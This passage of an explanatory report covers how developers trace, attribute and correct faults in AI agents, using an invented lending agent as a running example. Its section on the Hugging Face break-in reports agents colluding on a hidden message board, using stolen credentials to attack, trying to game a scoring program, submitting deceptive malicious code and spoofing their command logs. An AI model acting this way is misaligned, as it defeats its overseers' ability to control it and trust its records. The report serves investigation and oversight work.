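A list of six errors leaves open which of them mattered. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, separate three things that other methods often call errors. An anomaly is something odd that had no effect on the outcome. An error is a wrong step that contributed to it, and a failure is the bad outcome itself. Their software connects errors to each other and to the failure in a causal error graph. If the invented agent had also opened the payslip twice, its graph might be:

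```
ERROR     fortnightly pay recorded as monthly income
   │
   │  causes
   ▼
ERROR     debt ratio of 43.3% instead of 20%
   │
   │  contributes to
   ▼
FAILURE   application refused

ANOMALY   payslip opened twice     (no causal link)
```

The software also estimates the repair value of each error as high, medium or low, depending on whether fixing that error alone would prevent the failure. In this graph, correcting the income would also correct the ratio, so a developer should start there. Correcting only the ratio would fix this decision but not the misreading of the income. A language model makes these estimates without testing any repairs, so a high estimate can justify trying a repair but doesn't show that the repair will work.

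Yang and colleagues tested the method on 100 failed runs, using reference graphs produced by AI agents. One agent drafted each graph and revised it with feedback from a second system. Claude Code and Codex then challenged and revised it until neither had objections. They agreed on 100 of 150 runs, and the benchmark kept only those. The new method beat Claude Code and Codex by an average of 9.0 points under a lenient comparison of graphs and 4.9 under an exact one.

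Human experts drew their own graphs for the same 100 runs, and the agents' graphs scored 71.5 for overall similarity to them. The researchers call this strong agreement, but the remaining room for disagreement is large compared with a lead of 4.9 or 9.0 points. Dropping the 50 disputed runs probably also removed many of the hardest ones. Separating anomalies from errors seems useful whatever the exact scores, because it gives reviewers a reason to ignore oddities that changed nothing.

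### Tracing an error to an agent

When several agents work together, a developer also needs to know which of them to change. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) studied systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Typically, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

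The method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations do not support, and compares that sentence with the material that the last agent received. If that agent added something unsupported or mishandled a citation, the method attributes the error to that agent and stops. Otherwise it finds the passage the sentence came from, moves to the agent that wrote that passage and repeats the comparison, until it reaches a mistake or an original web page. Each comparison covers only one agent's inputs, so it is much easier than checking a sentence against hundreds of full documents.

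In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the method attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent, however, they found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of the researcher's. The results differ partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because of the rule for attributing errors. If the researcher leaves a claim without a citation and the orchestrator uses it, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator, on the grounds that it should not have relied on uncited material. A method that looked for the earliest mistake, as AgentRx does, could attribute the same error to the researcher. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors that the orchestrator either made or could have stopped.

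The automatic verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues also tried two repairs. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 64.5% to nearly 70%. The standard errors are around four points, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain.

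### What the scientist saw in the plots

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (November 2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues traced errors through a team of one scientist and several agents. The team ran three sessions of X-ray measurements on nanoparticle films. Separate agents operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots, and a lead agent coordinated them. The system kept every message, and language models later extracted the corrections and identified who had introduced each error, who had caught it and who had reported the fix.

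The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the session, and caught 41–48%. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. The agents mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs. They also caught the scientist's mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

The scientist often caught results that made no physical sense. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the plot showed the points still on a 0.05 mm grid. The recorded setting was correct, so checking it alone would not have revealed that the program wasn't applying it properly. The agent responsible for choosing the positions then repaired the code.

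Luthra and colleagues had other models and a person check the reconstructed chains of events. The models confirmed 79–94% and the person 62–86%, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single chain. The pattern comes from one scientist working with one set of agents. The counts include only errors that somebody corrected, so the number that nobody noticed is unknown.

A plot could help the invented lender in the same way. If employers' letters give each applicant's annual salary, an operator could plot twelve times the recorded monthly income against that salary, with one dot per application. Most dots would lie on a diagonal line. The 120 misread applications would form a second line at 46% of the correct height. For example, an applicant who earns 39,000 a year but has a recorded monthly income of 1,500 would be plotted at 12 × 1,500, or 18,000. The operator could see that something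 was wrong with a whole group of cases without suspecting the pay period or opening a single trace.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of this on a very large scale. OpenAI had given its agents cybersecurity tasks, many of them accidentally impossible, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Around 700 joined the attack. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

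The investigators reconstructed much of what happened by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They identified the agent that started the board on 8 July and the one that posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and they followed the attack as it spread on 11 July. The agents' written reasoning suggested that their main goal was to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could make it wrongly pass them on impossible tasks. The sequence of events is based mostly on recorded actions and messages, but the conclusion about the agents' goal depends on their written reasoning accurately reflecting why they acted.

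The first batch of evidence was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the batch was, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI estimated from a larger check that the batch covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

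OpenAI then used a simpler test and supplied transcripts that mentioned the board's location. METR drew another 100 messages and found the likely agent behind 99 of them and the exact action behind 93. It concluded that the agents in the new set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that their transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. Comparing the board with the transcripts can reveal missing transcripts because the two are separate records. Reading the first 285 transcripts more carefully would not have shown how many were missing.

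The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators searched for moments when an agent saw the current time, for example by running a date command, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the day of an event, but where there are few known times, they may not show which of two agents acted first.

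Some of the records were false because the agents had learned to replace the system that ran their commands. A transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. A hash chain would not have helped, because the output was already false when it entered the log. Every case that METR found was a small and obvious test. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but it cannot rule them out, and its search had missed some spoofing by the agent that started the board.

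Language models did most of the reading, and they were often unreliable. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The models also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the model that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

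About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that METR used for its analysis, so METR also had to consider whether the model might mislead it. METR noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have caught them. The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. METR is less sure of these findings than of those from simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand, but it could not have examined that much material in the time it had without the models.

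## Turning a fault into a proposed change

After an operator at the invented lender finds the 120 misread payslips, somebody has to decide what to change. The loan officer could overturn one refusal, a developer could rewrite the agent's instructions, or the lender's managers could stop the agent from refusing anyone. Only the last two changes could protect future applicants, but an applicant the agent has already refused would still need that refusal overturned.

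### Six levels of change

| Level | Change in the invented case | What it repairs | Who can make it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single result | Overturn the refusal | One decision | Loan officer |
| Input data | Correct the recorded income to 3,250 euros and score the application again | One applicant's record, and later decisions that use it | Loan officer |
| Instructions | Tell the agent to find the pay period and convert the pay | Future payslips, if the model follows the instruction | Developer |
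| Tool or check | Have ordinary code convert the pay, and stop if the period is missing | Future payslips, if the model reads the period correctly | Developer |
| Features or weights | Train the language model on more payslips | Every later use of that model | Provider |
| Policy | Require an officer to approve each refusal | Future refusals, whatever the fault behind them | Lender's managers |

The trace helps the developer choose a level. The change usually belongs at the first step that received correct information but produced a wrong result. In the invented trace, that step is the language model's reading of the payslip, so the developer should change the model's instructions or add a check on its output.

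A change to a later step can make the result look right while the fault remains. If the lender lowered the pass mark from 30 to 24, this applicant would pass with the recorded score of 24.7. But people with correctly recorded incomes who can't afford a loan would also pass, and applicants with misread incomes and larger debts would still fail.

Code is more dependable than an instruction here because it multiplies by 26/12 every time. Retraining the model would be slow and could affect how it reads everything else. Requiring human approval could catch faults nobody has found yet, but only if the officer sees the payslip as well as the score. Changing the agent does not help the people it has already refused, so the lender also has to correct the data and decisions in the 120 existing cases.

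### A change request

A good change request lets a developer act without having to investigate the fault again. For the invented case it might look like this:

```
CHANGE REQUEST 31   (invented)

Evidence          Application 412, refused with a score of 24.7
                  read_payslip returned "Pay period: fortnight.
                  Pay: 1,500.00 EUR"
                  The model returned monthly_income = 1500
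                  With "fortnight" changed to "month", it still
                  returned 1,500 in ten runs out of ten

Suspected cause   Instructions 11 ask for monthly income and do not
                  mention pay periods (not confirmed)

Proposed change   The model returns pay and pay period separately
                  Code converts them to monthly income:
                    week x 52/12, fortnight x 26/12, month x 1
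                  Any other period goes to an officer

Cases affected    120 of 2,000, from a search for "fortnight"
                  Wrongly refused: unknown until rescored

Success           All 120 replayed incomes equal pay x 26/12
                  Application 412: income 3,250, score 48, approved
                  Incomes from monthly payslips stay the same

Until then        Fortnightly payslips go to an officer
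```

The evidence and the suspected cause have separate entries so that a developer who doubts that the instructions are to blame can still use the evidence. The number of affected cases shows how urgent the repair is, and the search term lets a reader judge whether the search could have missed payslips with different wording.

The conditions for success have to be specific enough that a test can show they have not been met. "Fairer treatment of fortnightly earners" would be hard to test, but a single replayed income of 1,500 euros would show that the repair had not worked.

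Few people who report a fault could fill in the whole form. The applicant knows how often they are paid, the officer can find the trace, and the developer can test the cause. The lender should therefore accept a report that contains only evidence and let others add the rest.

### Correcting a model through its explanation

Some systems let users make the repair themselves by editing the explanation on the screen. Teso and colleagues distinguish several ways for such a correction to take effect. It can alter the model's parameters directly, add or correct training examples, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards and leave the model as it was. Developers can also retrain the model with a penalty:

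```
loss = prediction error + λ × influence of inputs the user marked irrelevant
```

A larger λ makes the model rely less on those inputs, even if its predictions on the training data get worse. This method suits neural networks, whose individual parameters most users cannot interpret.

In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions and the user corrects the explanation. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out seven principles for this kind of direct correction and describes EluciDebug, a prototype built on them that sorts messages into two folders.

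| Principle | How EluciDebug applies it |
| --- | --- |
| Be sound: don't present the model as simpler than it is | Shows how words and folder sizes produced each prediction |
| Be complete: leave out nothing important | Lists every word the model uses, including those missing from the current message |
| Don't overwhelm the user | Starts with ten words |
| Be actionable: let people edit the explanation itself | Users add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change their importance |
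| Be reversible | Offers unlimited undo |
| Always honour feedback | Keeps a user's adjustment in proportion as new messages arrive |
| Show small changes | Marks each rise or fall in confidence with an arrow |

EluciDebug can follow these principles because its model, called naive Bayes, is simple. It multiplies a folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the new message, given that folder. The folder with the larger product wins. The probability of a word is

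```
                 p + F
Pr(word) = ─────────────────
           total p + total F
```

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Suppose the hockey folder has 90 real and 10 imaginary word occurrences, and "goalie" accounts for four of the real ones and one of the imaginary ones. Its probability is (1 + 4) / 100, or 5%. If a user drags the bar for "goalie" up and this raises its p to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 4) / 110, or about 14%. If the real count later doubled to eight, EluciDebug would raise p to 22 so that the new messages didn't gradually dilute the correction.

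Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The model started with five hockey messages and five baseball messages, and participants had 30 minutes and 1,185 unsorted messages to improve it. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages as hockey or baseball. The table gives averages. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model puts the wrong messages in a folder or leaves out ones that belong there.

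| | Labelling only | EluciDebug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Gain in F1 per action, short word list | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

When the model used a short word list, people who could edit the words (the EluciDebug group) achieved more per action and ended up with better models than people who could only label messages. But plain labelling produced the best models of all when Kulesza and colleagues let the model use every word. That comparison used only the labels and ignored the word corrections, and the EluciDebug group had supplied about a quarter as many labels as the other group. Correcting an explanation therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce, such as when a lender first receives an unfamiliar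 kind of payslip. Three EluciDebug users labelled no messages, so a system that offers both methods should encourage people to use both.

The difference in understanding is harder to interpret because only the EluciDebug group could see a list of important words during the test. Most of the EluciDebug group's advantage came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size, although EluciDebug had displayed that effect with every prediction.

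### Editing the curves of an additive model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets users directly edit additive models, which give each input its own curve. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it, level it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. During editing, the program displays the model's accuracy for all cases, for the selected range and for a chosen group such as women. It saves each edit with a time, an identifier and a note of the reason, and users can undo any edit.

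A physician and several researchers used the program GAM Changer to edit a model that predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. The model gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger, perhaps because it had seen so few of them. The team raised the older patients' risk to match that of slightly younger ones. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit wrongly moved two from low to high risk. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, which someone watching only that figure would hardly notice, but the two were 7% of the 28 patients in the edited range. The program also showed that the edit affected women disproportionately, since more women live to that age.

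The same model gave people with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals treat them sooner and more intensively. The pattern may be accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit could deny those patients the care that kept their risk low. The team deleted the effect. Accuracy on past patients can't show whether the deletion was right, because the patients with asthma had already received the extra care. The edit was a decision about how the hospital should treat people, so it belongs partly to the policy level.

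Seven data scientists tried the program on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model's curve gave people with almost no debt a worse score than people with a little debt. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought people should not be punished for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable with the edit and wanted to ask finance experts first. The participants disagreed about what a lender should do, and more data would not necessarily have settled that.

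All seven participants gave the program the top rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the website of a related software library. Nobody measured whether their edits improved the model. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undo and live feedback can't prevent harmful edits.

Two participants said they had to remove strange patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants. That is reasonable, but a strange curve can also be a sign of faulty data. Suppose the invented lender trained a repayment model on its own log. Some people with a recorded debt ratio of 43% would really have a ratio of 20% and would repay reliably, so the curve might look oddly favourable at high ratios. Smoothing the curve would hide this sign and leave the recorded incomes wrong.

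### Forking an agent's run

A user can correct an agent built on a language model at a particular step and let it continue from there. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a program for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. It saves every agent's state before each new message. When a user edits an earlier message, the program restores the states from that moment and continues in a new session. The restoration is only approximate.

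In the invented case, a developer could fork the run at the model's reading of the payslip and replace 1,500 with 3,250. The scoring tool would then return a debt ratio of 20% and a score of 48, and the agent would approve the application. This would be useful evidence for a change request because the developer changed only one value. If the agent still refused the application, there would have to be a second fault in a later step. When the later steps involve a language model, the developer should run the fork several times, since a different outcome could be due to chance.

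A fork doesn't undo what the first run did outside the agent. The loan database still lists the application as refused, and the letter may be in the post. The fork should therefore work on a copy of the database, and a person should correct the real one.

Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents while designing VibeTrace. These users found that letting an agent continue after a mistake could spread the error, while restarting threw away good work. In a later session, one participant asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose the colours and visual style without asking. He forked the run just before the agent began to build, so the new branch kept the earlier discussion of the application's features. He then told the agent to agree on the design with him before building, and it asked him several questions.

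### Turning a correction into an instruction

A fork repairs only one run, so the agent may make the same mistake the next day. VibeTrace therefore tries to turn corrections into skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for relevant tasks. A language model first judges whether the correction is informative, safe and likely to apply to other tasks. It then compares the original and corrected runs and drafts a skill that describes when to use it, what to do differently and how to proceed. After another automatic check, VibeTrace adds the skill, or revises, merges or removes existing ones. The meal application led to a skill for settling the visual design before building, which the agent used in a later project. VibeTrace also records the run and feedback behind each skill, so users can trace an instruction to its source.

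A skill for the invented agent might be:

```
When       reading income from a payslip
Change     do not assume that the pay is monthly
Proceed    return the pay and the pay period separately;
           if there is no period, pass the case to an officer
```

The first line matters as much as the others, because a skill containing only "multiply pay by 26/12" would turn a correct monthly income of 3,250 euros into 7,042.

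Yan and colleagues tested the method on software repairs. VibeTrace built skills from 30 tasks, and the agent then attempted 20 others five times each. It succeeded in 65% of attempts without skills and 68% with skills based on feedback. The success rate without skills had a standard deviation of about three percentage points between runs, so the gain could easily be chance. With skills based on the traces alone, the success rate was still 65%. The time saving is clearer. The average task took 229 seconds instead of 268, and the standard deviation between runs was 16 seconds.

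All the feedback in this test came from software. The benchmark's checking program decided whether each repair worked. If a repair failed, the researchers' software forked the run with a stock hint to look for the root cause more carefully and keep the fix small. A user could have supplied facts the agent lacked, such as a preferred design, but could also have been wrong. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well VibeTrace learns from people.

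### Complaints and flaw reports

Many people who notice a fault can't fix it themselves. The invented applicant has no access to the agent, and a lender that bought its agent may be unable to change it. People can use a complaint to seek a remedy in one case, or a flaw report to describe behaviour that could affect many people. A flaw report can also come from somebody with no case of their own, such as a debt adviser who has seen several clients refused after submitting fortnightly payslips.

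A lender that accepts flaw reports should give each one a number, attach any traces it can find, pass it to whoever can fix the flaw and tell the reporter what happened. Some reports should stay private until the fix is ready. For example, if a particular phrase on a payslip made the agent record a higher income, publishing the report immediately would help people who forge payslips.

Even a good channel misses the faults that people don't notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user had not intended. The search missed about a third of the failures that human annotators had marked in a test sample, so the real number is probably higher. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated most severe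 were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study did not test whether people would notice these failures, but if the participants are right, complaints will under-represent the worst faults.

Participants also remembered many failures only after the researchers described concrete examples. A specific question such as "We used a monthly income of 1,500 euros. Is this correct?" would therefore probably reveal more misread payslips than a general invitation to complain.

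### Legal rights to an explanation and a review

In the EU, an applicant has a legal right to several things that a lender might otherwise treat as optional. Most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

| Provision | What a person can demand | Invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 15 | A copy of their data and, for fully automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic | The recorded income of 1,500 euros, and its effect on the score |
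| GDPR Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate data | An income of 3,250 euros |
| GDPR Article 22 | For fully automated decisions with significant effects, a human review and a chance to contest the decision | An officer looks at the refusal |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The agent read the payslip, calculated the score and refused |

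Article 22 generally bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects but allows exceptions. The right to human review applies when the lender relies on the person's consent or on the decision being necessary for a contract.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what counts as meaningful information under Article 15. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data it had used and how. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula alone would not. An agency that considers the information a trade secret must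 give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The invented lender would probably not meet this standard by saying "your debt ratio was too high". It would come much closer if it named the recorded income and explained how that affected the score.

The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, and the right to information about the logic, don't cover a decision that a person genuinely makes with a system's help. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act can cover such a decision if it is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and has a significant adverse effect. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't include a right to contest the decision.

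None of these provisions entitles the applicant to have the agent changed. At best, the applicant gets a corrected income and an approval, which are the first two levels of change. The other 119 people with misread payslips may know nothing about it. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so a lender that knows about the misreading can't ignore these people, but one person's successful challenge doesn't automatically start a search for similar cases. The lender could require an operator to search the log for the same error whenever an officer corrects an input, and to open a change request if there are more cases. Repairing the agent also doesn't resolve the complaint of someone it has already refused.

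### The Claude Code logs

In early 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found evidence in their own logs that it had got worse. Claude Code stores its sessions on the user's computer. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports an analysis by Claude itself of 6,852 session files from four software projects, containing 234,760 tool calls made between 30 January and 1 April.

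| | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis attributed the fault to shorter reasoning. The agent's written reasoning had disappeared from the stored sessions in the second week of March, but each reasoning block still carried a signature. In 7,146 earlier blocks, the length of the signature and the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.971, so benvanik used the signatures to estimate that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. The analysis proposed that Anthropic disclose cuts in reasoning, sell a tier with guaranteed deep reasoning, report the number of reasoning tokens, and monitor users' corrections as an early warning.

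The evidence of a change was stronger than the diagnosis of its cause. benvanik had also gone from running at most three sessions at once in February to running five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects, so part of the change could come from different work.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed part of the users' analysis. He wrote that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and that its absence from the stored files had probably influenced their result. That doesn't fully account for the estimate from the signatures. He also named two changes that would have affected the amount of reasoning. From 9 February, the newest model decided for itself how long to reason, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. In another reply, Cherny said he had read five transcripts submitted by a user. The effort setting was high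 throughout, but the turns in which the agent invented facts contained no reasoning. He suspected that the February change was the cause and suggested a setting that turned it off.

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed three faults:

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| After an idle hour, the software deleted earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | 26 March | 10 April |
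| An instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic fixed all three problems by changing settings, code or instructions, without changing the models. It said it reversed the default because of user feedback. It also said that people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples online had made it possible to find and fix the problems. It didn't mention the log analysis.

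Users reported a real decline and obtained changes, but these sources don't show that the log analysis caused any particular repair. The dates only partly match. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 two weeks later, before any of the three faults existed. The change of 9 February fits that drop better, but Anthropic did not list it as a fault. The 25-word limit came after the period the analysis covered.

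It took weeks to get this far. Anthropic wrote that it began investigating in early March, that the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that its own use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it lacked transparency. The token counts that benvanik requested would have shortened the argument, because users could have checked how much the agent was reasoning without seeing the reasoning itself.

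## Testing a proposed change before adopting it

A change to a rule can alter the result in every later case that meets the rule's condition. Teso and colleagues count this as an advantage of letting people edit rules, because one edit can correct many cases. But an edit with a badly chosen condition can also cause errors in many cases, and the person proposing a change has usually looked only at cases that went wrong.

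### Edits that made systems worse

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested a website that recommends articles by comparing them with keywords from articles the user has already read. Ten graduate students played information analysts and collected material on two topics, school shootings and contaminated food. For one topic, each student could see, delete and add keywords, and the recommendations changed immediately. For the other, they used a version that hid the keywords.

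| | Keywords hidden | Keywords editable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected items that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |
| Main events covered, school shootings | 78% | 71% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The students did worse with the editable version but rated it slightly higher, though the difference in ratings was not significant. Students who edited more also tended to get worse recommendations. On the school topic, 94% and 100% of the top 20 recommendations were relevant for the two students who changed nothing, compared with 30% for a student who deleted 15 words and added one. Deletions seemed to do about four times as much harm as additions.

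Only five people used the editable version for each topic, so these figures are rough. The cause is also uncertain, because the student with 30% already had poor recommendations at the start of the second session and may have been trying to repair them. Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students deleted words to get rid of news that they had already read but that still counted as relevant. They also summarise an earlier study by Waern, which found that users' edits could improve poor profiles but typically harmed good ones, and that users could not tell which profiles were good and which were poor. Ahn and colleagues had hoped to solve this by showing users the effect of each edit immediately, but it did not work. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also advised caution in *NewsMe*, after testing another news site with editable profiles.

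In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) show how an edit can look like an improvement when it is not. They gave 25 people with some training in machine learning a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Participants decided whether the model should use each of 56 words. For each word, they saw the model's F1 score with and without it, calculated on 100 reviews. By the end, the average score had risen from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews but fallen from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 others. The fall could be due to chance, but the improvement clearly did not carry over to new reviews.

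Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different datasets, learning algorithms and ways of choosing words. No strategy significantly improved results on unseen data. Editing helped in a few settings, but those models were poor to begin with and remained worse than unedited models.

Editing words did help EluciDebug's users when there were few examples, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing words helped a model with at most 50 training documents. Waern's finding about poor profiles fits the same pattern. Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to choosing words for this kind of text classification, but their experiment is still a good reason to test a change on cases that weren't used to design it.

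### Replaying the invented log

Change request 31 would have the invented agent read the pay period from each payslip. Suppose an operator proposes a simpler rule as change request 34. Code would multiply the pay by 26/12 if the last two pay dates on a payslip were within 16 days of each other, which is a fortnight plus two days to allow for weekends. This rule would need no change to the language model's instructions and no work from loan officers.

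To test it, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the present version, by saving the model version, instructions, tools, settings and scoring formula together under one number.
2. Replay the logged cases through the frozen version and compare the results with the log. If they differ, something else has changed since, and the developer might wrongly attribute its effects to the new rule.
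3. Replay the same cases through the new version, using a copy of the database and with letters switched off.
4. Compare every field as well as the final decision, because a wrong income doesn't always change the decision.
5. Read every case that changed. If the log is too large to replay in full, replay a random sample and read every changed decision in it.

| Invented replay of request 34 | Misread before | Correct before | Total |
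| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with the rule | 114 | 1,871 | 1,985 |
| Wrong with the rule | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

The rule changes 123 incomes and reduces the number misread from 120 to 15, or from 6% of applications to 0.75%. At five minutes each, one person could read all 123 cases in about ten hours. Reading only 20 of them would miss all nine errors the rule introduces about 19% of the time. Reading a random sample of 200 from the whole log would take ten times as long as reading those 20 and would miss all nine about 39% of the time.

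Comparing the two versions would not reveal the six payslips that are still wrong, because both versions record the same income for them. The lender knows about them only because it had already listed the 120 payslips. In this example, a public holiday delayed one payment, so the dates were 17 days apart.

### The nine new errors

All nine belong to people with a monthly salary who also received a bonus. One was paid on 28 February and got the bonus on 10 March, so the rule treated a monthly salary of 3,250 euros as fortnightly pay and recorded 7,042 euros a month. This applicant repays 1,500 euros a month and has been in the job for four years. The error lowers the debt ratio from 46.2% to 21.3% and raises the score from 21.8 to 46.7, so the agent would approve the loan instead of refusing it, although the applicant probably can't afford it.

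The old fault understated incomes, while this one overstates them. Complaints rarely reveal wrongful approvals, so the lender might not find out until the applicant misses a payment. The two mistakes may not be equally bad, so subtracting nine from 114 could be misleading.

The total also depends on how many people in the log received bonuses. The nine cases are about 0.5% of the 1,880 monthly payslips. If more than about 6% had a second payment within 16 days, as might happen in December, the rule would create more errors than it removed. The developer could learn this by reading the nine cases, but not from the fall in the total.

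Some mistakes won't appear in the replay. Suppose the invented log contains no weekly payslips. Weekly pay dates are seven days apart, so the rule would treat 750 euros a week as fortnightly pay and record a monthly income of 1,625 euros instead of 3,250. The developer therefore needs to add made-up payslips for situations the log doesn't contain, such as weekly pay or a change of employer.

### Different outputs from the same input

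A replay is a fair comparison only if the proposed change is the main difference between the two runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate the other things that can vary and how far a developer can control each:

| What can vary | Possible example at the lender | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of tokens | The model reads one payslip in two ways | Fix the random seed if possible, and repeat the run |
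| Calculations on the server | Two almost equally likely tokens swap places | Repeat the run, or control the server |
| Text given to the model | Somebody has rewritten the guidance on payslips | Use the saved text |
| Tools and their surroundings | A credit register lists this month's debts | Reuse the recorded response |
| Time | The agent calculates years in the job from today's date | Set the clock to the day of the application |

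A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software often picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, the setting in the invented trace, the software normally picks the most probable token. The output can still vary, because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101 but (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down after each addition.

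Servers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other customers' requests can therefore slightly alter the probabilities for the lender's payslip. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this the main reason nearly all hosted language models give varying outputs for the same input, whatever type of chip they run on.

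*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across models, processors and batch sizes. It reports that probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. A model's reading of a clear payslip should therefore be stable, but its reading of an ambiguous one could change. Once one token differs, the model continues from the changed text. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate how this can determine whether an agent looks up a customer's order or passes the case to a person.

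*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. The paper also mentions that OpenAI returns a fingerprint with its models' answers to help developers track changes in its systems. If the fingerprint changes during a replay, the developer should consider starting again.

### How many times to repeat a run

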